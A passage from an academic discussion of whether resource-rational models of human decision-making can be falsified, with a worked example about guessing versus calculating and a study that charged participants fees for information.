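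That reply clarifies what they meant but only partly answers the charge. No experiment can refute the method, because a researcher can always revise a failed model's assumptions and try again. But an experiment can refute a particular model, provided the researcher fixes the goal, the beliefs and the value of time and effort in advance or measures them in a separate task. For example, a person should guess when calculating would gain 30 cents but take time worth 50 cents, and should calculate if the stakes double and the gain rises to 60 cents. If the person still guesses, that refutes the model. A researcher could save it by saying that thinking is more tiring when the stakes are high, but would need evidence for this other than the choice the model failed to predict.

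The case that people choose optimally within their limits also fails if a model with the same limits predicts new choices just as well without assuming optimality.

Krueger and colleagues ran a test close to the strict one by charging participants a known fee for each piece of information. Participants mostly adjusted their strategies in the predicted direction, but they earned only 57% as much as the optimal strategy. Burdens on participants that the fee did not cover could explain less than a quarter of the shortfall. By the standard set in advance, the participants' shortcuts were sensible but far from the best available.
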